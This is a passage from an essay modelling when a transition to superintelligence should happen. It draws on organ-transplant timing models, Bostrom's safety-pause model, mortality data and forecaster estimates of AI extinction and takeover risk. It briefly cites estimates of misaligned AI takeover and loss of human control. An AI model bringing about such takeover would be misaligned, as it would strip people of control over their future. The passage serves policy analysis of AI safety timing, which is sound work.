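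For a 60-year-old woman with one type of liver disease and the best of ten possible donors, the best policy is to wait until her MELD score rises above 14. With the worst donor, the threshold is 20. A poorer liver offers fewer years after surgery, so she has less reason to give up the years she could live before it. With some very poor livers, it is best never to have the transplant. If the disease progresses faster and nothing else changes, the threshold stays the same or falls.

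This threshold is a state of health, while in the basic timing model it is a level of transition risk. The liver patient also has a different reason to wait, which is that the years before surgery are worth having, even though the operation's prospects get worse. In Bostrom's worked case, the years before the crossing hardly count, so the case for waiting rests almost entirely on preparation.

The reasons to wait differ for other treatments. In *The Optimal Time to Initiate HIV Therapy Under Ordered Health States* (2008), Bailey and Shechter weigh the benefits of postponing therapy, which are avoiding side effects, delaying drug resistance and keeping future treatments available, against the risk of death or permanent damage to the immune system.

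### How far the analogy goes

The medical cases support the basic structure of Bostrom's argument, but they also show that the best time to act depends on how much danger success would remove and on how the hazards change over time.

The most obvious difference is that surgeons have data on comparable cases. Alagoz and colleagues used records of more than 28,000 patients across the United States. But in *Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities*, Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts (2017) worry that some critical health states are too rare in such data for reliable estimates. Two large trials also did not settle the right aneurysm threshold. There are no records of previous transitions to superintelligence, so although the same formula can be used, its inputs and the date it gives are much less certain.

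Surgeons also learn by operating, so a patient who waits may benefit from earlier operations on other people, including fatal ones. If a transition happens only once and failure is final, nobody can wait for others to go first. Progress along the preparation curve then has to come from research and practice that stop short of the transition itself.

Surgical deaths are also largely independent. Suppose 1,000 people each face a 3% risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 30. If they have separate operations, about 30 will die, and the chance that all of them die is practically zero. If a single event determines whether they all live or die, there is a 97% chance that nobody dies and a 3% chance that everybody does.

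Bostrom's basic calculation averages individual life expectancies, so it gives the same best date whether risks are separate or shared. A model that counts the survival of the group, or the people who might be born later, gives different dates. A thousand separate operations pose almost no threat to the group's survival, while the shared event has a 3% chance of killing everyone. Ordinary deaths during a wait are also mostly independent, and new people are born in the meantime, so it is a mistake to treat humanity as a single patient with the death rate of its members.

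Timing models have no term for consent, so two operations with the same risks and benefits have the same best date even if one of the patients has refused. The ADAM trial, by contrast, excluded anyone who couldn't give informed consent, and every patient in EARLY TAVR consented in writing. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against their will does something seriously wrong, even if the operation raises their life expectancy. Likewise, showing that a transition would be good for people on average doesn't show that a company or government has the right to impose it on them.

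A defender of early crossing can reply that delay also happens without everyone's consent. Someone who is dying now might gladly accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, and a decision to wait takes that chance away. I think this is a good reply to the claim that only crossing needs a justification, but it doesn't make the two choices equivalent. In medicine, patients can stop an operation by refusing it, but wanting one doesn't entitle them to put anyone else at risk. Patients can also choose different dates for surgery, while a transition that affects everyone happens on the same date for all of them.

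The liver model contains a small version of this problem. The donor risks death for someone else's benefit, and Alagoz and colleagues leave that risk out of the calculation. That simplification is reasonable when the donor has agreed to the operation and the only remaining question is the best time for the patient to have the transplant. In a technological transition, many people could bear a similar risk without having agreed to it.

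## How the shape of the preparation curve moves the date

Patients with small aneurysms could reasonably wait because the danger was low at first and rose later. The date for a technological transition similarly depends on when preparation reduces the risk. The basic model assumes that preparation removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year, but some of the risk may be impossible to remove, progress may slow once the easy problems are solved, or most of the progress may come late.

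The examples in this section start with a transition risk of 50% and a background hazard of 2.5% a year. Except where stated, they ignore the value of life before the crossing, which made up less than 1% of the total in the worked case of the basic model. The best date is then the one with the highest overall chance of success, and by Binder's rule we should keep waiting as long as

−p′ > m0 × (1 − p)

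This marginal test compares the fall in transition risk from a little more waiting with the background danger.

### Curves that flatten out

On the exponential curve, the risk falls at the rate r × p, and the stopping threshold is m0/(m0 + r). If preparation removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 19% and the best wait is 9.1 years.

Suppose instead that preparation can never bring the risk below some floor, f. The curve is then

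p(t) = f + (p0 − f) × e^(−r·t)

Preparation now works only on the part of the risk above the floor, so the risk falls at the rate r × (p − f). The stopping threshold becomes

p* = (m0 + r × f) / (m0 + r)

With a floor of 5%, the threshold rises from 19% to 23%, and the best wait falls from 9.1 years to 8.6.

The best date to cross is earlier when some of the danger is permanent. A 5% floor acts like a separate danger that people have a 95% chance of surviving whenever they cross. It lowers the chance of success by the same proportion on every date, so it doesn't affect which date is best. The removable risk starts at 45/95, or about 47%, so the best date is the same as on an ordinary exponential curve starting at 47% instead of 50%.

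A higher floor shortens the best wait further. With a floor of 20%, the best wait is 6.4 years, and above about 38% it is best to cross immediately. Evidence that much of the risk is irreducible is therefore a reason to cross sooner, unless the floor is so high that never crossing is better.

Progress can also slow down without ever stopping. A simple curve with diminishing returns is

p(t) = p0 / (1 + k·t)

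Here k sets how fast the risk falls at first. If k is 1/9, preparation removes 10% of the risk in the first year, just as on the exponential curve, but only 5% of the remaining risk in the eleventh. The risk takes nine years to halve and another eighteen to halve again.

The risk on this curve falls at the rate k × p²/p0. When the risk has halved, a year of preparation therefore removes a quarter as many percentage points as it did at the start. On the exponential curve it would still remove half as many. The stopping condition is

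k × p²/p0 = m0 × (1 − p)

which gives a wait of 6.9 years and a crossing at a risk of 28%.

| Preparation curve | Best wait | Transition risk at crossing | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 9.1 years | 19% | 64% |
| Exponential with a 5% floor | 8.6 years | 23% | 62% |
| Diminishing returns | 6.9 years | 28% | 60% |

Mistaking one curve for the other has little effect on the chance of success. Someone who expects the exponential curve but faces diminishing returns will wait about two years too long, which lowers the overall chance of success by only half a percentage point. The opposite mistake lowers it by about as much. This is fortunate, because both curves give a risk of 45% after the first year, so no one could tell the curves apart from early results.

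Diminishing returns can also lengthen the wait when the background hazard is low. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 38 years on the exponential curve and about 60 years with diminishing returns. After 38 years, the risk from the transition is below 1% on the exponential curve, so further waiting can reduce it very little. With diminishing returns, that risk is still nearly 10%, and another year of waiting removes about 0.2 percentage points of it while adding only about 0.1 points of background risk.

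### When progress comes late

On all three of these curves, each year of preparation removes fewer percentage points of risk than the year before. The gain from waiting another year therefore shrinks over time, while the expected loss grows because there is a better chance of success to lose. Once the loss exceeds the gain, it does so at every later date, so the first date that meets the marginal test for crossing is also the best date.

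This no longer holds if progress can speed up. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for ten years while researchers look for a method that works. Once they find one, the risk falls by 20 percentage points a year until it reaches 10% in year 12, and it stays there.

The risk of crossing isn't falling today, so under the marginal test we should cross now, with a 50% chance of success. But the chance of surviving for 12 years is e^(−0.3), or about 74%, and a crossing then will have a 90% chance of success. Waiting therefore gives an overall chance of success of about 67%.

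| Crossing date | Marginal test | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Cross | 50% |
| In 5 years | Cross | 44% |
| Just before the fall in year 10 | Cross | 39% |
| In 11 years | Wait | 53% |
| In 12 years | Cross | 67% |
| In 20 years | Cross | 55% |

The test is correct about the next few months on every one of these dates. Crossing today is better than crossing next year, but it doesn't follow that today is the best date. The test switches from "cross" to "wait" in year ten, which is the worst date to cross in the first twelve years. On a smoother version of the curve, the two sides of the test would be equal at about that point, so someone who only solved for equality could pick the worst date.

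We therefore have to calculate the overall chance of success for crossing today and for crossing at every date when the test switches from "wait" to "cross", then choose the date with the highest chance. Gan gives the same warning for a more complicated model of pauses in AI development, where comparing neighbouring dates can't rank start dates that are far apart.

Waiting for a late breakthrough is worthwhile if

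e^(−m0·T) × (1 − p(T)) > 1 − p0

where T is the date at which the fall in risk is complete. In the example, T can be as late as 23 years from now. The breakthrough also doesn't have to be certain. If people would cross in year 12 whether or not it came, it would need to be at least 44% likely.

For ten years, though, this curve looks exactly like one on which preparation never achieves anything, and on that curve it is best to cross now. People can't tell from the record of progress which curve they are on, so the case for waiting has to rest on a specific reason to expect the breakthrough. A wrong guess also loses much more than it does with the flattening curves. Crossing now gives up 17 percentage points if the breakthrough was coming, and waiting 12 years gives up 13 if it wasn't.

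### A burst of progress once the technology exists

Bostrom gives a reason to expect progress on superintelligence safety to come late. Before a system capable of the transition exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and theories about what the real one will be like. Once it exists, they can run it in constrained environments, look for ways it fails, change how it works, and use its abilities to speed up their research. He calls the resulting gains a "safety windfall". Progress will then slow, because researchers will solve the easiest problems first.

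His multiphase model therefore divides the wait into two parts. Phase 1 runs until the system could be deployed, and safety progress during it is moderate. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that date and deployment, and progress during it is very fast at first and then slows in steps. If r_k is the preparation rate in a given phase and Δt_k is the time spent there, the transition risk is

p = p0 × e^(−Σ r_k × Δt_k)

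The table below shows the pause in one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which the system already exists. The thresholds in the last column come from the simple formula m0/(m0 + r).

| Part of the pause | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the starting risk left at the end | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| Next year | 25% | 52% | 8% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 40% | 33% |
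| After that | 2% | – | 55% |

The threshold jumps whenever progress slows. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and has fallen to 26% after 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. That is above the 8% threshold that applied until then but below the 33% threshold that applies afterwards, so the best time to stop is exactly when the fast progress ends.

Bostrom's own calculations also include discounting and the diminishing value of extra years of life, but the best pauses still mostly end at the same points. In this scenario, he finds that the best pause is zero for a starting risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each nonzero pause ends when a phase ends.

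A simpler version shows why the starting risk matters so little. Suppose the risk falls by 60% in the first year after the system exists and by 5% a year after that. The threshold is then about 3% during the first year and 33% afterward.

If the risk starts at 50%, a one-year pause lowers it to 20%, and people should cross then. Their chance of success is 78%, compared with 50% if they cross at once. If the risk starts at 90%, one year lowers it only to 36%. This is still above the threshold, so the best pause is about 2.8 years. But the extra 1.8 years raise the chance of success only from 62.4% to 62.6%, so crossing after one year would be almost as good.

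The best pause is exactly one year for any starting risk between about 7% and 82%, so people who disagree sharply about how dangerous the transition is could still agree on how long to pause, as long as they agree on when the fast progress will end. On the ordinary exponential curve, by contrast, doubling the starting risk at a 10% rate of preparation adds more than six years to the wait.

The pause is short partly because the background danger is ordinary mortality. If we use a background hazard of 0.1% a year and count only humanity's survival, the threshold after the first year is about 2% instead of 33%. The best pause is then about 47 years, starting from a risk of 50%.

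### Speed before the capability, a pause after it

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The reason for the speed is less obvious than the reason for the pause, because the burst of progress comes whenever the capability arrives. Getting there sooner doesn't make the burst any larger, and it leaves fewer years for research beforehand.

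Those years are worth less, however, if a burst will follow them. Suppose that research before the capability removes 5% of the risk each year. If there is a burst and the risk at the crossing would otherwise be 20%, another year of this research lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. But people have a 2.5% chance of dying in that year and missing an 80% chance of success, a loss of two points, so it is better to skip the year. If there were no burst and the risk at the crossing were 50%, the same research would be worth about 2.6 points and the loss would be only 1.25, so it would be better to keep the year.

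In general, hurrying toward the capability makes sense if the risk at the crossing, after the pause, will be below m0/(m0 + r1), where r1 is the preparation rate before the capability. This threshold is 33% in the example. If the risk will be higher, the slower early research is still worth the delay.

Bostrom gets some extreme results when he lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the length of the pause. In one scenario, the capability is ten years away by default and early research removes 5% of the risk a year. If the risk today is 50%, the best date for the transition is 1.3 years from now, with no Phase 1. If the risk today is 95%, the best date is ten years from now, about when the capability would have arrived anyway.

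In practice, nobody could skip ten years of development, and Bostrom doubts that the arrival date is easy to change. He thinks it depends mostly on how hard the technology is to develop and on investment driven by competition. He also thinks small changes to the length of the pause probably matter more than equally small changes to the arrival date. His advice about the pause is therefore better supported than his advice about the arrival date.

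How fast to go also depends on which hazard we use. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the threshold for hurrying is about 2%. Reaching the capability today and pausing for a year gives an 80% chance of success, while taking ten years to reach it, followed by the same pause, gives 87%. Speed would do no harm if people could then pause for decades instead of a year, since research would continue at the same 5% a year.

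### Is it better to learn late?

Gan asks when a single 12-month pause for safety research should begin, using a model in which AI systems are dangerous during development as well as at a final crossing. His scenario covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over this period is 75%, a figure he takes from a forecasting group's judgment.

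| How safety research behaves | Best month to begin the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause begins at once | Chance of catastrophe with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity constant, knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples, knowledge lasts | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity constant, half the knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Productivity triples, half the knowledge is lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

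Learning first is best or nearly best unless stronger models make the research more productive and what researchers learned from weaker models also stops being useful. Even then, waiting for the better models lowers the risk by only three percentage points.

Gan's conclusion differs from Bostrom's largely because their models place the danger at different points. In Bostrom's model, the transition risk arises only when people deploy the system, so nothing goes wrong if researchers learn most of what they need at the last moment. In Gan's model, late learning leaves all the earlier steps unprotected, and a pause near the end keeps people exposed to systems that are already very dangerous. At the usual level of safety research, a month's pause does more harm than good from about month 16 onward.

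But Gan also tests a much weaker windfall, in which the productivity of safety research triples over the whole period. In Bostrom's scenarios, the preparation rate jumps to between 11 and 23 times its previous level as soon as the capability arrives. Gan's results show that a modest improvement in research tools isn't enough to justify saving the pause for the end, but they don't rule out a late pause if gains as large as Bostrom's are real.

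### If the early gains do not appear

Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect the windfall, but no data. The table compares reaching the capability today, when the risk is 50%, with reaching it in ten years. Until the capability is reached, research removes 5% of the risk each year. Afterward, either the windfall removes 60% in the first year or research keeps removing 5% a year.

| Plan | Success if the burst comes | Success if it does not |
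|---|---|---|
| Capability now, then a one-year pause | 78% | 51% |
| Capability in ten years, then a one-year pause | 67% | 54% |
| Capability now, no pause | 50% | 50% |
| Capability in ten years, no pause | 55% | 55% |

If both plans include the pause, speed gains 11 percentage points when the burst comes and loses 3 when it doesn't. Speed is the better choice if the burst is more than about 22% likely.

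Without the pause, going faster is worse in both cases, because people reach the dangerous step sooner, with less research behind them, and never get the gains that justified hurrying. Even with the burst certain to be available, going faster would be the worse plan if the pause had less than about a 29% chance of happening. Anyone who uses this model to argue for faster development therefore needs good reason to think that developers will pause when they reach the dangerous step.

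People who hurried and found no burst could also extend the pause. If progress stayed at 5% a year, they should wait about eight years, until the risk falls to 33%. Their overall chance of success would be about 55%, the same as if they had taken ten years to reach the capability. In the model, hurrying doesn't lower the chance of success if the pause can last as long as necessary.

That result assumes that having an undeployed system is no more dangerous than having none. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around this time, they are more likely to rise than fall, because systems close to the capability could spread bioweapons or help cause a major war. When he doubles the mortality rate during the pause, the best pause in the scenario above shortens from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 years if it is 80%.

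In the case without a burst, doubling the hazard removes nearly all the benefit of waiting. The stopping threshold rises to 49%, so people who hurried to the capability should pause for only about three months. Their overall chance of success is 50%. If they had taken ten years to reach the capability and then crossed immediately, their chance would have been 55%.

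## Estimating the background hazard, the starting risk and the rate of preparation

The examples so far use a background hazard of 2.5% or 0.1% a year, a starting risk of 50% and, in most cases, preparation that removes 10% of the risk each year. Good data exist only for the death rate of living people, and they don't support a constant 2.5%.

### The death rate of people alive today

Bostrom's model uses a hazard of 2.5% a year. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he rounds the difference to 40 remaining years and divides one by it. But he also gives the number of deaths as 170,000 a day, which in a population of 8.2 billion is a hazard of about 0.76% a year, less than a third of the one he uses. INED's *All countries*, which reproduces United Nations figures, gives a similar world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people, or 0.77%.

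A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives a sensible average remaining lifetime but far too many deaths in the early years. A constant 0.77% gives the right number of deaths this year but implies that the average person will live another 130 years.

No constant rate can serve both purposes, because most people die old. According to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024), the UN expects more than half of all deaths in the late 2050s to occur at age 80 or above. Most people alive today are decades away from that age, so this group's hazard starts low and rises as the group ages.

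A life table, which lists the chance of dying at each age, shows how fast the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older. The calculation applies the death rate for each age to the people now that age, moves the survivors forward five years and repeats. It leaves out anyone born later, as the person-affecting standard requires. The results below are approximate because they use rounded age groups and death rates that roughly reproduce the UN's world totals. They also assume that the death rate at each age stays constant.

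| Years from now | Hazard for people alive today | Share still alive | Share still alive at a constant 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 92% | 78% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 82% | 61% |
| 30 | 1.7% | 71% | 47% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 58% | 37% |

The hazard starts slightly below 0.77% because some of the people who die this year are babies born during the year. It takes more than 40 years to reach the 2.5% that Bostrom's model applies from the first day.

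This makes a big difference to the best date. Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and preparation removes 10% of it a year. If we count only the chance of living to see a successful transition, a constant background hazard of 2.5% a year gives a best wait of 9.1 years, and a constant 0.77% gives about 19. Binder's rule still works for the rising hazard if we use the hazard at each date instead of today's. It gives a best wait of about 15.5 years, when the transition risk has fallen to 10%.

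So assuming a constant rate makes the estimated best wait about six years too short. This error matters less than its size suggests, because the chance of reaching a successful transition changes little near the best date. Attempting the transition after 9.1 years gives a person alive today a 75% chance, compared with 78% on the best date.

The lower hazard also makes slow preparation worth waiting for. If the starting risk is 50% and preparation reduces it by 1% a year, a constant hazard of 2.5% doesn't justify any delay. The hazard from the life table justifies a delay of about seven years, although waiting that long raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point.

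### If mortality changes before the crossing

The life table assumes death rates at each age stay the same. Bostrom considers what would happen if they changed sharply around the time the capability arrives. In his optimistic case, ordinary mortality falls at that point to 1/1,400 a year, the same level a successful superintelligence would have brought.

The best pauses are longer in this case, but not dramatically longer if people discount later benefits at 3% a year. Most of the safety progress in his multiphase model comes early in the pause, and further delay reduces the discounted value of the benefits even when nobody is dying. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the pauses become much longer if the starting risk is high.

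The effect is even stronger without discounting. The threshold in the basic model is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), which is zero when m0 has fallen to m1. Success would then not reduce ordinary deaths, so there would be no reason to stop preparing while any risk remained. If life after the transition were also twice as good as life before it, the threshold would be about 0.3%, and preparation that cut the risk by 10% a year would take about 47 years to bring it down from 50% to that level.

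An expected improvement can affect the date before it arrives. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then expose people to about as much danger as 9.5 years at today's rates (five years at the full rate, then 45 at a tenth of it), so it might make sense to wait the full 50 years.

The forum commenter DaystarEld complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats life extension without superintelligence only as a sensitivity check, so in his main tables he implicitly puts its chance near zero. The criticism is fair, because the deaths of existing people are the main harm from delay in his paper. A reply in the discussion of Bostrom's post agrees that better longevity medicine would make it best to wait longer, but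 says that technical progress has been slow so far. Bostrom also points out that new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people all over the world.

The missing probability matters more for some breakthroughs than for others. Suppose a treatment cuts everyone's death rate by 90% ten years from now. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best wait rises from 15.5 years to about 32. But nobody has to predict the treatment today to benefit from it, because the best wait was already longer than ten years without it. People would see the treatment arrive and could then postpone the crossing. A forecast matters much more if the treatment would come in 25 years, or if the starting risk is low enough that the crossing would otherwise happen soon.

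Mortality could also rise, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), global deaths were 6.2% above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9% above in 2021. An increase of 17.9% would raise the hazard from 0.77% to about 0.91% a year, which would hardly change the date if it lasted only a year or two.

The doubled mortality in Bostrom's pessimistic case is much more than double the current death rate. At 1/20 a year, about 415 million of the people alive today would die in the first year, compared with about 64 million now, so the case shouldn't be considered moderate. If we double the life-table hazard instead, the best wait falls from 15.5 years to about 11.

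### The danger to humanity as a whole

We can't measure existential risk by counting past cases, since there haven't been any. But the length of time humans have survived puts an upper limit on the risk from natural causes.

*An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to limit the natural extinction rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural events had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000/14,000), or less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, and the paper considers the true rate likely to be lower than that. Using the longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers this likely limit to 1 in 870,000 a year.

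Only survivors can look back and do this calculation, which could bias the result. Even if most species like ours died out early, every species that asked the question would find a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall argue that this bias is unlikely to change the bounds much, partly because the bounds fit with how long other mammal species last and how often mass extinctions happen.

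The argument doesn't work for dangers that are only decades old. We can't infer the risk of nuclear war from two hundred thousand years without one, because nobody had nuclear weapons for almost all of that time. The estimates for these newer dangers are judgments. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics.

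Using the whole 1 in 6 as the background hazard for a transition to superintelligence would be a mistake, because most of it is the risk of the transition itself. Counting that risk also as a danger of waiting would make delay look worse the more dangerous the transition is. Without the AI risk, about 7.4% a century is left, or 0.08% a year, which is close to the 0.1% in Binder's example. Including the AI risk would more than double the hazard, to 0.18% a year.

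Which risks count as background also depends on what success would achieve. Superintelligence might protect people from nearly everything on Ord's list. A universal defence against pandemics would do nothing about nuclear war, so for that transition only the pandemic risk on his list counts, about 1 in 30 a century, or 0.03% a year. Harm from AI systems already in use is harder to classify. It counts as background if it continues during the wait and success would end it, but not if it happens only because of the transition.

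### Where forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 to improve on individual judgments like Ord's. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the method. About half of the 170 participants were experts and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then with a mixed team, and could revise their answers after each stage. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030 and, on some of the other questions, for predicting other participants' answers.

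The two groups still disagreed after the discussion. Their final median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, including AI, were about 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Spread evenly over the period, that is roughly 0.01% and 0.08% a year. The gap is wider for new biological dangers. Clancy estimates from the tournament answers that the experts' figure for annual extinction risk from these dangers is 140 times the superforecasters', and their figure for annual deaths is 20 times as high.

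The forecasts also suggest that the hazard isn't constant. One question asked for the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humans within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The experts' medians were 1.22%, 8% and 10.25%. If we treat each set of medians as one person's view, the experts expect a hazard of about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05% a year after that. The superforecasters expect about 0.06% and then 0.05%.

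By the experts' estimates, much of the danger of waiting falls within one twenty-year period. A protective transition in 2030 would spare people that danger, but by 2060 they would have lived through most of it. A model with a constant hazard can't show this difference because it assigns every year of protection the same value.

Clancy regards the tournament forecasts as the best available and leans towards the superforecasters. The superforecasters have the better record, but only on short-term questions, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about extinction. The forecasts also cover only what the participants could foresee in 2022. A background hazard of 0.01% to 0.1% a year seems defensible to me. That range is very wide, even though this input has the longest history behind it.

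### The risk of crossing now

For superintelligence, nearly all the evidence about the starting risk, p0, comes from asking people, and the answers depend on whom you ask and the exact question.

The largest survey is by Grace and colleagues, who in 2023 questioned researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. About 2,800 people replied, roughly 15% of those contacted. One version of the question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another version asked for the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, even though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined.

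The two versions went to different random groups, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference between the groups' answers still shows how rough the estimates are. The means were well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. 85% of the researchers didn't reply, so we can't rule out that unusually worried or unusually dismissive researchers were more likely to take part.

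Other estimates are much higher or lower. Gan takes his 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and notes that in 2022 Samotsvety, another forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 3% among the experts and 0.4% among the superforecasters.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
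|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Catastrophe during 18 months of development at full speed | 75% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5–10% (medians) |
| Tournament experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |

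Only the 75% is close to an estimate of p0, because it describes what would happen without extra preparation. The others are estimates of whether catastrophe will happen at all, so they also reflect the chance that the transition never takes place and whatever safety work people do beforehand.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives by then. If only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, the risk given a transition is 12.5%. If the forecaster also expects the transition in 20 years, with preparation removing 5% of the remaining risk each year until then, the risk of making the transition today is about 35%. Someone who used the original 10% as p0 in a timing model would count the same preparation twice and make the transition too early.

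The definition of catastrophe also has to match the outcome the model is used to evaluate. A permanent loss of human control is a complete failure in a model of humanity's prospects, but some or all of the people alive at the time might survive it. Bostrom notes that his calculation can define the risk as the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. If there is a 50% chance of misaligned superintelligence and it would kill half of humanity on average, that share is 25%. This adjustment makes sense only if the survivors' lives would still be good, and several of his commenters think those lives could be worse than death.

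### How fast does preparation work?

We have no direct measurement of the preparation rate. Surgeons can compare how many patients died from an operation in one decade and the next, but this transition happens only once. To make the same comparison, we would have to run it many times with this year's safety methods and many times with next year's. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research "in units of hazard". He got his own figure, a reduction of 8.3% a month, by fitting his model to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

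Changes in forecasts do not reliably measure the rate of preparation. If the median risk forecast drops from 10% to 8% in a year, research may have made the transition safer, or forecasters may have learned that it was never as dangerous as they thought. Only the first would be evidence that waiting reduces the risk. Steady progress could also leave the forecast unchanged, if forecasters had already allowed for it.

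A better survey would ask the same people every year how likely catastrophe would be if the transition happened immediately. Their answers would still reflect both changes in the problem and changes in their opinion of it, but respondents could at least say which was which.

Another possible proxy is the output of safety research. AI tools can speed up some of this work, and Gan reports an argument by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that current models let safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. Gan calls this a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on, which seems right. Automated researchers that solve test problems twice as fast as people would double the preparation rate only if those problems are a fair sample of what could go wrong and the speed of solving problems is what limits safety progress. If the main obstacle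 is checking whether a solution will still work on a much more capable system, producing solutions faster won't help much. The tools might also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, in which case each year would bring more safety research but also a harder problem.

The rate of preparation also depends on how hard people try. In Gan's scenario, giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing power makes it only 2.7 times as fast. That is an assumption about diminishing returns, not a finding, but some such assumption is unavoidable. A rate estimated at today's level of effort may be far too low for a pause in which thousands more people work on safety, and too high for one in which everybody stops work.

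Data from other industries show how quickly a dangerous activity can get safer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) finds that passengers' risk of death on commercial flights fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is an average fall of about 7% a year over half a century. If the risk of the transition fell at that rate from a starting level of 50%, the best wait under the life-table hazard would be about 17 years.

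Investigators could learn from each airline crash and make later flights safer, which a one-time transition doesn't allow. Aviation is also a biased choice of example, because we remember it for becoming so safe. In the UK aneurysm trial, by contrast, surgery was no safer for the patients who had it later. Evidence from other industries shows that 7% a year is possible over a long period, but not that it is typical.

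That leaves guesses, which vary widely. The 2022 estimate that risk falls by one percentage point a year from a starting level of 50% amounts to a relative fall of 2% in the first year. Gan's monthly figure amounts to removing about 64% of later hazard in a year. Bostrom's table ranges from no progress to 99% a year, though he says some of these values may be unrealistically extreme.

### Which input matters most

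The table below starts from the life-table hazard, a starting risk of 50% and preparation that removes 10% of the risk a year. With these inputs, the best wait is 15.5 years. Each row changes one input, and the last column shows how many percentage points of the overall chance of success people would lose by waiting 15.5 years anyway. In the rows for existential risk, success means that humanity survives, rather than a particular person.

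| Input changed | New value | Best wait | Loss from waiting 15.5 years anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background hazard | Constant 2.5% | 9 years | 3 points |
| | Constant 0.77% | 19 years | less than 1 point |
| | Existential risk without AI, 0.08% | 40 years | 7 points |
| | Natural extinction only, 0.0001% | 103 years | 10 points |
| Starting risk | 5% | 0 | 9 points |
| | 10% | 3 years | 6 points |
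| | 25% | 10 years | 1 point |
| | 75% | 19 years | 1 point |
| Yearly fall in risk | None | 0 | 7 points |
| | 1% | 7 years | 1 point |
| | 5% | 18 years | less than 1 point |
| | 20% | 11 years | 2 points |
| | 50% | 5 years | 8 points |

The background hazard affects the transition date most, mainly because its value depends on whether we count the deaths of living people or the extinction of humanity. More data can't settle that choice. If we count the deaths of living people, the UN figures leave the date uncertain by only a few years, unless mortality changes drastically.

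The starting risk matters a great deal when it is low, but much less above 25%. Someone who accepts the tournament experts' estimate should cross immediately, while someone who accepts Samotsvety's should wait about ten years, assuming for now that both are estimates of p0. Trebling the risk from 25% to 75% adds only about eight years to the wait, and people who plan for 50% lose about one percentage point if the true risk is 25% or 75%.

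The preparation rate's effect on the dates is harder to see, because the wait is short at both ends of the range. But the rate has the largest effect on the best achievable chance of success, which is 50% with no preparation and about 95% if preparation halves the risk every year. No existing evidence shows which of these rates is closer to the truth.

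## Valuing what a successful transition brings

The tables for the background hazard and the other inputs compared dates mostly by the chance of success. That works when success is worth far more than life as it is now. If the benefit is smaller, the years before the transition matter too, and the best date depends on the size of the benefit.

A successful transition could lengthen people's lives, improve each year of life, or make people richer. All three raise C, the value of life after success in Bostrom's formula, relative to A, the value of carrying on as now. How much wealth adds depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

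### How big does the prize have to be?

The table below varies only the life expectancy after success. As in the basic example, people have 40 years left without a transition, the risk starts at 50%, and preparation removes 10% of it a year.

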